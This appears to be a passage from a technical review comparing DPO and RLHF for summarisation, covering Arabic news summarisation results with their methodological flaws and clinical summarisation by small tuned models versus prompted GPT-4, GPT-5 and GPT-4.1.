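Many languages have few preference labels. In *Optimizing Abstractive Arabic Summarization via RLHF and DPO with Llama 2*, Kahla and Yang reused human ratings from their earlier project. Three people had scored six older models' summaries of 97 articles. Kahla and Yang used the 1,746 scores to train a reward model for RLHF and converted the same scores into 2,309 records for DPO. They applied both methods to Llama-2-7B and to mT5, a smaller multilingual model, after SFT on two collections of nearly 50,000 articles each. The table gives the ROUGE-1 scores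 out of 100.

| Model | AraSum test set | XL-Sum test set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, SFT only | 4.64 | 2.24 |
| Llama 2 with RLHF | 4.95 | 2.34 |
| Llama 2 with DPO | 4.72 | 2.45 |
| mT5, SFT only | 4.56 | 1.49 |
| mT5 with RLHF | 3.46 | 0.63 |
| mT5 with DPO | 2.81 | 0.53 |

With Llama 2, RLHF scored better on one test set and DPO on the other, each by 0.2 points or less. With mT5, both methods made the scores worse.

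These figures can't be used for a ranking. The same mT5 model scored 33.2 on AraSum in the earlier project but 4.6 with the newer version of the ROUGE software, and Kahla and Yang could not reproduce the old score. A likely cause is that the software's standard settings discard characters outside the Latin alphabet, which would leave little but numbers to compare. Nobody read the final summaries to see which were better.

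The training also differed in ways unrelated to the two methods. RLHF training used many more articles than the 97 with ratings, while DPO used only those 97. The learning rate for DPO was 500 times Rafailov and colleagues' default, which could by itself have damaged the models.

The DPO data may also have been faulty. Six summaries give 15 possible pairs, or 45 comparisons by three raters, but Kahla and Yang counted 153 per article before removing duplicates. That is the number of pairs among all 18 ratings, so the data seem to compare a strict rater's score with a generous one's, and even a summary with itself. With so few articles, asking the same three people to compare a sample of the new models' summaries would have been more informative than any ROUGE score.

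*NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a summariser for Norwegian news with few or no new preference labels. The developers used a translated CNN/Daily Mail dataset and rewarded the model for summaries close in meaning to the reference summaries. This is reinforcement learning, not DPO, and it inherits the weaknesses of those references.

Legal citations are another source of free pairs, because anyone can look them up. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) uses Ukraine's national register of court decisions to map which decisions cite which statutes, then builds DPO pairs from that map by corrupting citations in three ways. The task isn't summarisation, but the same approach could train a model to cite the right statutes in summaries of judgments. According to the paper, these pairs are easier to tell apart than the accuracy figure suggests. A model might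 learn to recognise the artificial corruptions and still make the subtler mistakes that language models make on their own.

### A small tuned model or a large prompted one

A developer who can send records to a strong general model may not need DPO. In *Clinical Text Summarization*, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) tested eight models on four kinds of medical summary. GPT-4 with worked examples in its prompt beat the open models, including those they had fine-tuned. Ten physicians who compared GPT-4's summaries with ones by human experts preferred GPT-4's 36% of the time and the experts' 19%, and rated the rest as equally good. The fine-tuning was supervised, so the study did not test DPO.

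Seethakantha and colleagues made a more recent comparison, using GPT-5 as the prompted model. The quality score in the table is the average of clinicians' ratings for consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance.

| Model | Unsupported or false statements | Quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 36 | 4.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 29 | 3.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, revising its drafts with a detector | 22 | 4.27 |
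| Llama-3.1-8B with DPO | 15 | 4.16 |

The small model trained with DPO made fewer than half as many errors as GPT-5, a gap too large to be explained by chance if the errors are independent. GPT-5's summaries were more fluent and relevant, so the choice between them depends on how much harm an error could do.

But DPO may not have been necessary to beat GPT-5. Gemma-3-4B, an open model half the size of the Llama model, also made only 15 errors without any training, and DPO reduced this to 13. One clinician counted Gemma's errors, while two counted those in the table and settled their disagreements, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, trying several small models costs far less than building a preference dataset. GPT-5 also worked without a detector, which had cut the Llama model's errors from 29 to 22 without any training.

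On ultrasound reports, Hao and colleagues' small model roughly matched GPT-4.1 for accuracy after SFT and beat it after DPO. The small model scored 4.62 after SFT and 4.82 after DPO, while GPT-4.1 scored 4.66 with the hospital's templates in its prompt. The small model's final lead in completeness was larger, at 4.82 to 4.20, but most of that came from SFT. GPT-4.1 was also the judge, so any bias towards its own writing would have worked against the small model.

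Both results come from narrow tasks with a fixed format, which suit a small specialised model. Neither large model received worked examples, which greatly helped GPT-4 in Van Veen and colleagues' study. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 also date from 2025, and much stronger general models have appeared since. A developer in late 2026 should therefore test a current model with a careful prompt and a few examples before collecting any preference pairs.

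Cost alone will rarely justify a tuned model. If a prompted model costs two cents a summary, and a local tuned model costs $20,000 more to build and maintain but almost nothing per summary, the local model becomes cheaper only after about a million summaries. Clinicians need to test the output of both, so that expense doesn't affect the comparison.

A hospital that may not send patient records to an outside company needs a model it can run itself. Van Veen and colleagues cite control over data and models as a reason to fine-tune open models, even though GPT-4 did better. Hao and colleagues designed their system to run on a hospital's own private cloud, where it should produce a report in about a second. For such hospitals, the relevant comparison is between a tuned local model and the best untuned model that their own machines can run.

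The same restriction applies to making the preference pairs. DPO-Clin used GPT-4o to rewrite reports, and UltraReporter used Google's Gemini models to assess drafts and match templates. Both worked with public or anonymised data, but a hospital that can't release even anonymised records needs tools that run locally, such as MedCAT or VERI-DPO's eight-billion-parameter checker.
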